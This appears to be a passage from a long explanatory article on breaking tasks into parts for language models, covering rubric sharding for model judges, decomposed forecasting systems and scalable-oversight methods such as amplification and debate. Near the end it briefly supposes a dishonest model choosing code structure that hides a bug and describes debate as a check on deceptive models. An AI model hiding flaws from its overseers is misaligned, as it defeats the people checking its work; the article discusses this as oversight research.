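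Groups of 32 also used far fewer input tokens than separate calls, roughly 50,000 instead of 1.16 million, because each call has to include the submission again. Akinwande and colleagues therefore recommend groups as large as the judge can handle. They don't establish why groups of 32 were also more accurate, but a judge may apply a more consistent standard when it evaluates related criteria together.

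### When one call is enough

Dividing a list among several calls doesn't help if the judge can already handle the whole list in one. In a test with software patches, Opus 4.8 could check each patch by reading it directly, and it judged up to 64 in one call. With eight patches in a single call, it rated a randomly chosen bad patch as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 75% of the time. This rose to 83% with 64 patches in a single call, but fell to 76% when the 64 were divided among four calls. Checking simple facts in short biographies also didn't get noticeably harder as the number of facts increased, at least up to 30.

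A single call can sometimes judge a long list accurately if it has a larger budget and is told to work through the items one at a time. The researchers gave Haiku 4.5 lists of multiplications, half of them wrong. With 64 on the list, an ordinary call scored 0.51 and a call with both changes scored 1.00, so there was no reason to split the list. Most of the gain came from the instruction, so developers should try a similar one before building anything more complicated.

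Another cheap option is a structured table, in which the judge writes each criterion's label, one supporting quotation and a verdict, all in one call. On the legal tasks, this did as well as dividing the criteria (kappa of 0.614 compared with 0.611). On the PaperBench submission, Opus 4.8 did about equally well with the table and with groups of four when there were 16 criteria. With 116 criteria, the table scored 0.570, below both the groups (0.743) and a plain single call (0.619). Asking for a quotation forces the judge to look for evidence on every criterion, but apparently the judge can't keep doing this over a long list.

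For short lists, even the table may be unnecessary. With Sonnet 4.6 and 16 criteria, a plain single call scored 0.772, the table scored 0.691 and groups of four scored 0.650.

### Splitting further inside a group

Once the criteria are grouped, the orchestrator could divide the work further or have several calls discuss each group. Akinwande and colleagues tested several ways to do this.

The best of them used two calls with opposite instructions, one to look for evidence that a criterion was met and the other to doubt it. A third call settled their disagreements. With Opus 4.8 on four PaperBench submissions, plain groups beat a single full-budget call by 0.098, and this version beat it by 0.147. But it added nothing on the legal or clinical work, and it cost about twice as much for each disputed criterion. Adding a round in which the two sides questioned each other made no difference. Repeating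 each group's call with the same prompt and taking a majority vote added only 0.011 in a test with Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers also tried splitting individual criteria. One call broke a criterion into two to four smaller checks, other calls made those checks, and a last call combined the results without seeing the work. This is closest to what Ought had in mind, but it lowered agreement in seven of the 11 combinations of dataset and judge. It lowered Opus 4.8's kappa by 0.152 on the legal work, though it raised Sonnet 4.6's by 0.118 on one PaperBench submission.

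On the clinical questions, this method made judges answer less often that a report gave no information. With Haiku 4.5, the share of such answers fell from 29% to 18%. A question about whether a trial's design was sound may have no answer even when each smaller question it is divided into seems to have one. Dividing a list of criteria is safer because the experts who wrote the list have already decided that each criterion can be judged on its own.

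### A model of the judge's capacity

Akinwande and colleagues explain their results with a simple formula. Suppose that a call has to return *n* verdicts with a total budget of *b*. The chance that it catches a criterion *k* that the work really fails is

$$\Pr(\text{caught})=\rho_k\cdot g\!\left(\frac{b}{n}\right)\cdot h(n)$$

The first factor, ρₖ, is the chance that the evidence could expose the failure. The second, *g*, rises with the budget for each verdict. The third, *h*, stays near 1 until the load *n* reaches the judge's capacity, then falls. A larger budget raises only *g*, but dividing the list of criteria lowers *n*, which raises *h*. Neither change helps if the evidence doesn't contain the answer.

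The multiplication test shows both effects. With 64 tokens per item, Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.819 with eight items in a call and 0.488 with 32. Doubling the tokens for 32 items raised kappa only to 0.615. The formula accounts for 91% of the variation across 12 combinations of load and budget. That figure overstates the support for the formula, because fitting separate values for three loads and four budgets takes about six adjustable numbers for only 12 results.

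The model also predicts that stronger judges should gain less from division. They did gain less on the legal and clinical work, but on the 116 PaperBench criteria, Opus 4.8 gained more from division, relative to the full-budget call, than any of the weaker models. The evidence on what overloaded judges miss is also mixed. On two large rubrics, Sonnet 4.6 reported checking only 16% and 27% of the criteria, as the model would predict. On the submission with 116 criteria, it reported checking all of them but still wrongly rejected 29% of those that were met. Either these reports are unreliable or something other than skipped criteria also causes errors.

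A developer can't work out a judge's capacity from the formula. The results suggest groups of about one or two criteria for Haiku 4.5 on the clinical questions and around 32 for Sonnet 4.6 on PaperBench. The practical approach is to have experts grade a sample, try several group sizes on it, and check whether a single call with more room does just as well. All the judges in the study were Anthropic models, so other models may need different group sizes even on the same work.

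Dividing the criteria also made it harder to mislead judges by presenting bad work favourably, but it protected them much less against persuasive arguments about each criterion.

### Do other studies agree?

A verdict on one criterion can change when the judge handles other criteria in the same call, even if the list is short. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts from separate calls with verdicts on the same criteria in a shared call. The open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria from a medical benchmark, with up to ten criteria per conversation. But all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match 30% of the time, so the changes seem to be spread across many criteria. Repeated runs of the same set-up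 agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

The researchers trained models to give the same verdicts when judging several criteria in one call as they gave when judging each criterion separately. For a smaller model judging answers to scientific questions, the share of sets in which every verdict matched rose from 22% to 59%. Because the training treats the separate verdicts as the standard, it makes shared calls more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

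Comparisons with human raters provide more modest evidence. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had models score essays on five qualities, such as organisation and word choice. On one essay topic, GPT-4o's rankings were slightly closer to those of human raters on four of the five qualities when each quality had its own call. For organisation, the correlation was 0.497 with separate calls and 0.448 with a shared one. Adding context and three example essays raised it to 0.544, but the same additions lowered it for the open model Llama 3.1. Both models date from 2024, and five qualities are few to score in one call, so a large effect would have been surprising.

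Human graders have a similar problem, called the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of a piece of work affects its scores on separate criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found it in model judges too. But when models and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

Separate calls also can't correct mistakes that judges make for other reasons. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language models on nine sets of human-graded work, once with whole rubrics and once with one criterion at a time, and reached the same main conclusions both ways. On all seven sets that mostly used graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human graders. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities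 instead of written reasoning. When Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), however, models' agreement with people was about 20 percentage points higher when they gave only pass-or-fail verdicts than when they could also award partial credit. Graders using pass-or-fail criteria still have to decide whether partly meeting a criterion is enough, which is probably why *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that model judges were stricter than experts.

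### Judging the whole work

All these comparisons assume that a list of criteria captures what makes the work good. An early paper, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), recommended judging qualities such as completeness, accuracy and clarity separately. The experts in the study often disagreed about which of two answers was better overall because they gave these qualities different weight. *iRULER* (2026) also supports using rubrics. Scores from a model with a rubric agreed better with two expert writing tutors than a comparison system's did (0.88 against 0.76 on a version of kappa for graded scales).

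The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the source of the legal tasks in the sharding study. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 lawyers either scored documents against a rubric or chose the better of two. The researchers combined the lawyers' judgements on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended order of quality. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, choosing between documents averaged 0.908 and rubric scoring averaged 0.150. Choosing was also faster, with a median time of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7.

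The difference looks much smaller for individual judgements. Lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The documents intended to be better were also usually longer. The researchers reversed the lengths in a follow-up test and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have been right roughly 56% of the time. This adjustment may be too large, since a more thorough legal document often has to be longer.

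The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers who chose between documents judged each one as a whole and had another to compare it with, while lawyers with a rubric scored each document by itself. Some of the advantage may come from comparing, which Ought's judges also did when they chose between two answers. The rubrics may not have suited the test either, since documents of different quality got the same number of points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. Still, all eight models tested as judges also did better when they chose between documents.

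For the legal results on sharding, Akinwande and colleagues measured how well a model reproduced the lawyers' verdicts on individual criteria. Those verdicts hardly separated the better documents from the worse ones, so a model could match them more closely without getting better at recognising good legal work.

Unlike a bare preference, a rubric can still show what is wrong with a document. Yang and colleagues suggest using criteria to inform a comparison instead of adding up points. A judge could receive two documents with separate verdicts on each criterion, then choose the better document overall. The judge would make only one decision in that final call and could notice strengths and faults that the criteria don't cover.

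## Does breaking up a question improve a forecast?

Researchers can test decomposition on forecasts without having to trust a judge, because anyone can see whether a predicted event happened once the deadline has passed. Lawyers, by contrast, may never agree on which of two documents is better. Decomposition can be tested in a similar way on facts that people have to estimate, and researchers were running such tests on people decades before language models existed.

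### Dividing a forecast

Suppose a city is building a tram line, and someone asks how likely it is to open by 31 December. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) One way to divide the question is by scenario. Let *A* mean that the line opens in time, and let *B* mean that the regulator issues a safety certificate by the end of September. Then

$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$$

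where *P*(*A* | *B*) is the chance of *A* if *B* happens. Three separate calls might estimate that the certificate has a 70% chance of arriving in time, that the line has an 80% chance of opening if it does, and that the line has a 10% chance if it doesn't. Code then combines them: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59, or 59%.

Forecasters can also use scenarios to estimate quantities. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) describes estimating the average value of a quantity under each of several possible events, then weighting these estimates by the events' probabilities. For the tram line, the quantity could be the number of passengers next year.

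A forecaster can also multiply the probabilities of everything that has to happen before an event can occur, much as the frog-cell estimate combined two quantities by arithmetic.

An orchestrator can also divide the work without breaking up the question. One call collects news about the tram line, and another looks up the *base rate*, or how often such projects open on time. Two more write arguments, one that the line will open and one that it won't. A final call reads all of this and gives a probability.

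The scenario formula is always true, so any error comes from the estimates. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a drivers' strike that would stop the line from opening whatever the regulator does, and none of the model calls took it into account. The real chance that the line opens is then 0.75 × 59%, or 44%. Every estimate would have been reasonable if a strike were impossible.

Multiplying the separate chances of several conditions can make a forecast too low. Suppose the line needs the certificate, the trams and trained drivers, and each has an 80% chance of being ready. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.8³, or 51%. But if one city office manages all of them, success with one makes success with the others more likely. If the trams have a 95% chance once the certificate has arrived, and the drivers have a 95% chance once the certificate and trams are ready, the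 chance is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 72%. The error can be larger with longer lists, since ten conditions with a 95% chance each multiply to 60%, even if they nearly always succeed or fail together and the chance of all ten is close to 95%.

The orchestrator can avoid this by asking each call how likely its condition is, assuming the earlier ones have been met. It then has to include those earlier conditions in each call, so the calls are less separate.

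### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. If *p*ᵢ is the forecast for event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over *N* forecasts is

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 59% for the tram line scores 0.17 if the line opens and 0.35 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. If the real chance is 44%, saying 59% instead raises the average score by about 0.02.

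A difference of 0.02 between two methods' scores is hard to detect because luck has a large effect on each score. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* estimates that detecting it reliably takes about 350 questions. Many of the differences in this field are smaller than 0.02.

### What happened when people divided estimates

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions about quantities. Half answered directly and half answered a series of smaller questions. To estimate how many American students dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, the second group estimated the population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out.

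The researchers measured errors as ratios, so if the right answer is 10, both 2 and 50 are wrong by a factor of five. Dividing the question did worse than asking it directly in one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. It helped most on the questions where students knew least. When the question was how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of answers to the divided version.

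This made decomposition look like a safe strategy. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that it wasn't. They suspected that it helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, and tested this on 280 people with ten new questions:

| Quantity | Right answer | Typical error factor, direct | Typical error factor, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
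| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
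| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Breaking up the question helped with five of the six large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but they reached that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a typical gain of about fourfold.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can make an estimate worse. The answer is a fairly small number, but the decomposed version started from the population of the United States, which people also got wrong. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the answer, so the parts were no easier to estimate. Errors in the parts also tended to be in the same direction, and multiplying the parts compounds such errors. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

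MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend dividing a question only if the answer is hard to estimate directly, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts don't strongly reinforce each other. The size of the answer is only a rough guide to whether these conditions hold, as the *TV Guide* example shows.

These studies tested estimates of facts, not probabilities of future events. Most of the large gains came from correcting answers that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Decomposition probably has less to correct in forecasts of events that could easily go either way, since few people would make an error that large, such as saying 5% when the real chance is 50%. It may help more with very unlikely events, where people could easily confuse one in a thousand with one in a million.

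The researchers also wrote the smaller questions themselves. In a side test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 people who wrote their own did somewhat worse than 11 who were given them, though the difference wasn't significant.

Ought tried to automate this step in 2019 by training GPT-2 to divide questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh. The model could learn from human examples only if they followed a strict format, with a formal restatement of the question, a list of quantities and a rule for combining them. Its steps matched human ones 15% of the time, but this doesn't measure how good its estimates were, since different splits can work equally well. A second GPT-2 system, which divided factual questions and sent the parts to Google, answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought called these results weak initial evidence.

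### A forecasting system, call by call

Most later systems did not break up the question. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched for relevant information, generated several forecasts and combined them. On average, it was nearly as accurate as the combined forecasts of people on competitive forecasting platforms.

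Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a more advanced system from Bridgewater AIA Labs. For the tram line, it would work like this:

1. Ten agents each receive the whole question. Each one searches the news, reads the results and decides what to search for next, without seeing the others' work. It then returns a probability and its reasoning. Suppose nine agents read about the certificate and say 60%, while one finds a report of a possible strike and says 30%. The average is 57%.
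2. A supervisor agent reads all the reasoning, notices the disagreement about the strike, and writes searches to settle it.
3. The supervisor reads the results and makes its own forecast, say 40%. It also rates its confidence that this is a change in the right direction. If its confidence is high, 40% replaces the average. Otherwise the average stands.
4. Code moves the result away from 50%, because models tend to be too cautious. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that says 60% when the real chance is 85%.

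The last step is a form of *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\sqrt{3}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This changes 40% to 33% and would change 80% to 92%. It makes a forecast worse if the original was on the wrong side of 50%.

No step divides the question into subquestions and forecasts each one separately. The supervisor comes closest, but it investigates only what the agents disagree about, much as Ought's judges did in the game with two experts. If all ten agents had missed the strike, the supervisor would have had no disagreement to investigate.

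### Which parts of the system help?

The team tested the parts separately on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets and data about world events:

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Using the supervisor instead of the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
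| Moving the average away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Search made the largest difference, and how agents searched also mattered. With the same search provider, the score was 0.1174 when the model had to choose its queries in advance. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

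The correction in the last row helped more than the supervisor or the averaging did, and it takes one line of code and no extra model calls. The supervisor's small gain depended on its searches. A model that read the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The full system scored 0.1076, the same as the corrected average in the table, so these figures don't show that the supervisor still helped after the correction.

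Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried combining forecasts in a similar way, but this did worse than a plain average in preliminary tests. In Murphy's own system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), an agent rewrites a short summary at each step, containing a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. BLF then averages the forecasts from five runs.

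Murphy reports results on the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier). Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. Keeping an organised summary raised the index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but gave no clear overall gain with GPT-5.4.

Averaging several runs can hide a useful observation made in only one of them, as one of Murphy's examples shows. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent noticed that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw, and its final forecast was 28%. The other four runs missed this, and the average was 57%. The site didn't make the change.

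### Weighing each side in a separate call

Murphy also tested a version in which separate calls considered each side. For each batch of search results, one call assumed that the event would happen and rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results looked. Another call did the same assuming that it wouldn't happen. Code then used the two ratings, *r*₁ and *r*₀, to update the odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{r_1+0.5}{r_0+0.5}\right)^{\alpha}$$

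With ratings of 8 and 3, the fraction is about 2.4. If α is 1 and the odds start out even, the probability rises from 50% to 71%. But if two articles report the same announcement, the formula counts it twice, which is the independence problem again. Setting α below 1 reduces this error by making each result count for less. With α at 0.35, the same ratings raise the probability only to 58%.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier Index of 65.7. When the model read the same evidence and stated a probability at each step, the index was 70.4. The formula did worse even though Murphy chose the best value of α using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured it. The ratings were probably too crude, and a single α can't separate new information from repetition. A model that reads all the evidence together might detect that two articles share a source.

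### Direct tests of subquestions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subquestions improve forecasts on 500 questions about politics, economics, law and other current events. An agent wrote three to five subquestions for each question. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro received that research and those forecasts, along with the original research, before making the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

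This result is encouraging but not conclusive. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions to check the role of chance, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time, just short of the usual 95% standard. That version also drew on extra research, which the team did two days later, when more news was available. A fairer test would put the same extra effort into researching the original question on the same day.

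The subquestions made the model's probabilities more realistic, but they didn't make it better at telling which events would happen. A Brier score has two parts that depend on the forecaster. *Calibration* measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and *refinement* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. With subquestions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement got slightly worse, dropping from 0.091 to 0.083.

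Subquestions may have helped because the models tended to overestimate how likely events were. Across the full set of 1,499 questions, 29% of the events happened, while the tested models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions almost never carry out a plan within three months of announcing it. Subquestions about the remaining stages may have made such delays easier to foresee. If so, a statistical correction based on past forecasts might give much of the same benefit for far less work.

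*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* provides a stricter comparison, because it kept the model and the available information the same throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 prediction-market questions in five arrangements. The agents could not search the web, but they could look up past market prices.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
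| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 55,000 |
| Average of three independent forecasts | 0.159 | 15,000 |
| A planner gives subquestions to three specialists | 0.162 | 49,000 |
| Three agents criticise each other's forecasts | 0.170 | 36,000 |
| Three agents revise until they agree | 0.181 | 15,000 |
| Market price alone | 0.152 | None |

The planner with subquestions did no better than the plain average and used 3.2 times as many tokens. On the questions where every arrangement produced a forecast, the two differed by only 0.0002. With 100 questions, none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

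Subquestions also had little chance to help in this experiment, because nobody could search for the answers and the price already reflected what traders knew. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, by contrast, every subquestion led to new research. This suggests that subquestions are useful mainly for finding information, and that dividing a question helps little if the parts draw on the same facts.

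### Checking forecasts against each other

Subquestions can also reveal mistakes. In a *consistency check*, a model answers logically related questions in separate calls, and the check measures how much the answers contradict each other. For example, the chances that the tram line opens and that it doesn't should add up to 100%. The chance that it opens and the mayor wins re-election can't be higher than the chance that it opens. ForecastBench creates some of its questions by joining events in this way.

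Separate calls are important here because a model that has just written that the tram line has a 59% chance of opening can easily subtract to get a 41% chance that it won't. Its two answers would then add up to 100% even if it had no stable view of the line.

For an event and its opposite, we can calculate exactly how much fixing a contradiction improves the forecasts. Suppose one call gives *a* as the chance that the tram line opens, another gives *b* as the chance that it doesn't, and *d* = *a* + *b* − 1. The orchestrator can replace *a* with the midpoint between *a* and 1 − *b*, and replace *b* with one minus that midpoint. The sum of the two squared errors then falls by *d*²/2, whether or not the line opens. If the answers are 59% and 55%, *d* is 0.14, and the average Brier score of the two forecasts improves by about 0.005. That is similar to the gain from averaging in the AIA Forecaster,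 and this repair is also a kind of averaging. For a contradiction of two percentage points, the improvement is only 0.0001.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. A model that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance always passes the first check, but its forecasts are useless. Similarly, if no call accounts for the strike, the answers may still be completely consistent.

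Consistency is therefore only a partial guide to accuracy, and its value as a guide probably depends on what produces it. The agents that had to revise until they agreed had the worst score of the five arrangements. In Murphy's tests, however, the written summary reduced the spread between repeated forecasts on market questions by about two thirds for both Gemini models, and their accuracy improved. With GPT-5.4, neither the spread nor the accuracy improved. These results measure agreement between answers to the same question, so they are only indirect evidence about logical consistency.

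Checks are most useful for showing where to look for something a forecast missed. The scenario formula gave the tram line a 59% chance. Suppose another call answers the whole question directly and gives 45%. The orchestrator can't tell which number is better, but it can ask what the second call included that the others left out, which might be the strike. Averaging the two numbers would lose this information.

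### How do models compare with the best human forecasters?

In early 2025, people still clearly outperformed bots in some forecasting contests. Alur and colleagues cite a report on first-quarter results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, headlined "Pro forecasters crush bots".

By November 2025, the AIA Forecaster had caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on ForecastBench. It scored 0.108 on the 498 questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the general public. The difference between the system and the superforecasters wasn't statistically significant. The questions were about past events, so search results could have revealed some outcomes. The team estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained later information, and dropping every forecast flagged for this barely changed the score.

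Busy prediction markets were harder to beat. On 1,610 forecasts about 322 such markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price didn't reflect.

Murphy used 400 questions from late 2025 to compare BLF with three systems that led ForecastBench on 20 April 2026. The models and the leaderboard have changed since then.

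| System | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| BLF | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (first half of the questions only) | 70.5 |
| Market prices and base rates, with no language model | 69.9 |
| Foresight-32B (second half of the questions only) | 69.3 |

All four systems received the market's estimate when there was one. Only BLF clearly beat the simple baseline overall, and nearly all of the evidence for this came from questions about data, such as share prices. On market questions, its lead over the market's estimate alone was small enough to be due to chance.

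BLF and the AIA Forecaster both give each agent the whole question, let it search, and combine several independent attempts. Neither uses separate forecasts of subquestions. This is the better place to start for someone building a forecaster, who can then test whether adding subquestions helps more than the same amount of extra research without them.

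## Can decomposition help people supervise models that know more than they do?

Christiano and colleagues used the example of a city choosing between two transit system designs to explain *iterated amplification*, a method that aims to produce a model with better judgement than the person who supervises it. If the city trained a model on how well such systems worked, it would have to wait about ten years for each new result. If it instead trained a model to agree with its planners, the model would copy their mistakes.

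### Learning from a person with helpers

The planner works with several copies of the model. One copy estimates what each design would cost, another looks for passengers whom a design would serve badly, and the planner decides how much weight each answer deserves. The team should judge the designs a little better than one copy could alone, so its answers can train a better model. The loop has three steps:

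1. A person receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of the current model, and combines the replies.
2. Training adjusts the model until it can predict the team's final answer directly from the original question.
3. The person receives copies of the improved model, and the process repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(*M*) for the procedure in which a person answers with access to model *M*. Each round then aims for

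$$M_{n+1}(q)\approx \text{Amp}(M_n)(q)\quad\text{for every question } q.$$

If the rounds produce a model that exactly matches the team it belongs to, that model satisfies the equation that defines HCH. In Filan's interview, Barnes describes each round as adding a level to the tree. The first model imitates a person working alone, the next imitates a person helped by that model, and so on.

A model can learn from a team of its own copies even if the team is inefficient, with ten copies together doing only 10% better than one. But the trained model answers in one step, and may work in a completely different way from the team. So reading the subquestions that produced the training data doesn't tell people how the trained model reaches its answers.

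Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a short hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to predict where an item ends up after *k* moves. The program could look up single moves, and it could split 2*k* moves into *k* moves followed by *k* more. This let it work out two or three moves without the model. Once the model had learned those, the program could use the model's answers to work out 4 to 7 moves, then 8 to 15, and five levels were enough to reach 63.

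A model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly, using about twice the computation per question, and needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program for each task. It needed so few because a second model learned to imitate the program and did most of its work.

Mistakes can build up from level to level, since each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If the model were right 99% of the time at the lowest level, and higher levels added no new errors, its answers at the fifth level would be right about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). In the experiment, this effect was small enough for the model to keep learning.

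The experiment shows that a model can learn this way without anyone giving it the right answers. It provides no evidence that people can split up the design of a transit system, because the program already had a method for splitting every question it received.

### Summaries of books that the judges hadn't read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method with real people. They trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although it could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book.

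People chose the better summary in each pair, and their choices provided the reward for training. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. Having people read a whole book first would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular new books, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some summaries written by people got these scores too, but the model's were much worse on average. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because the final summary contained errors from every level.

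Some of those errors were impossible to detect from the text for one step alone. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge who saw only that passage could easily approve this. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes, such as growing resentment between two characters, that build up through many small details, none important enough to appear in a chapter summary.

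This experiment hid text from the judges to save them time. The model didn't understand novels better than the judges did, and any of them could have judged a summary by reading the book. Many current models can fit a whole novel in one context window, so they no longer need to summarise it in pieces, but people who check their summaries still have limited time to read.

### Rewriting programs so that people can repair them

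In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who had all the text but often lacked the skill to use it. They recruited 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, and chose 30 competition problems for which GPT-4 had written faulty programs. The programmers spent 177 hours on the study. Models rewrote each program as a set of smaller functions with descriptions, without changing its results on the test cases.

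To measure how much a rewrite helped, the researchers recorded *s*(*t*), the share of test cases that the program passed after someone had worked on it for time *t*, and added this up over the session:

$$\eta=\int_0^T s(t)\,dt$$

A rewrite scores highly if people can fix it quickly. The models received examples of high-scoring and low-scoring rewrites, along with programmers' comments, and used them to criticise a draft, revise it and choose among several versions.

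| Programs that people fully repaired | Original program | Rewritten program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With this help, non-experts did slightly better than experts without it. They also reached the same level of partial success in 12 minutes instead of 40. In one program, the rewrite put two special cases into their own functions, which made it easy to notice that a third was missing. Rewriting made little difference on problems that people could already fix quickly.

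When people guessed which of two rewrites would be more helpful, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples, and GPT-4 did better. This is a problem for methods in which a person chooses the subquestions, since people may be bad at telling which ones will help them.

The study shows that a model can help people find a mistake that it failed to avoid itself. But GPT-4 hadn't solved any of these problems, so the study doesn't show people supervising a model that knows more than they do. GPT-4 also wasn't trying to hide anything, and a dishonest model could presumably learn to choose functions that make a bug harder to see.

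### When nobody can find the flaw

*Debate* is meant to deal with dishonest models by having two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The argument narrows until it reaches something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that uses a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

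The 2018 proposal included a proof that such a judge could settle extremely hard questions. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw in a false argument.

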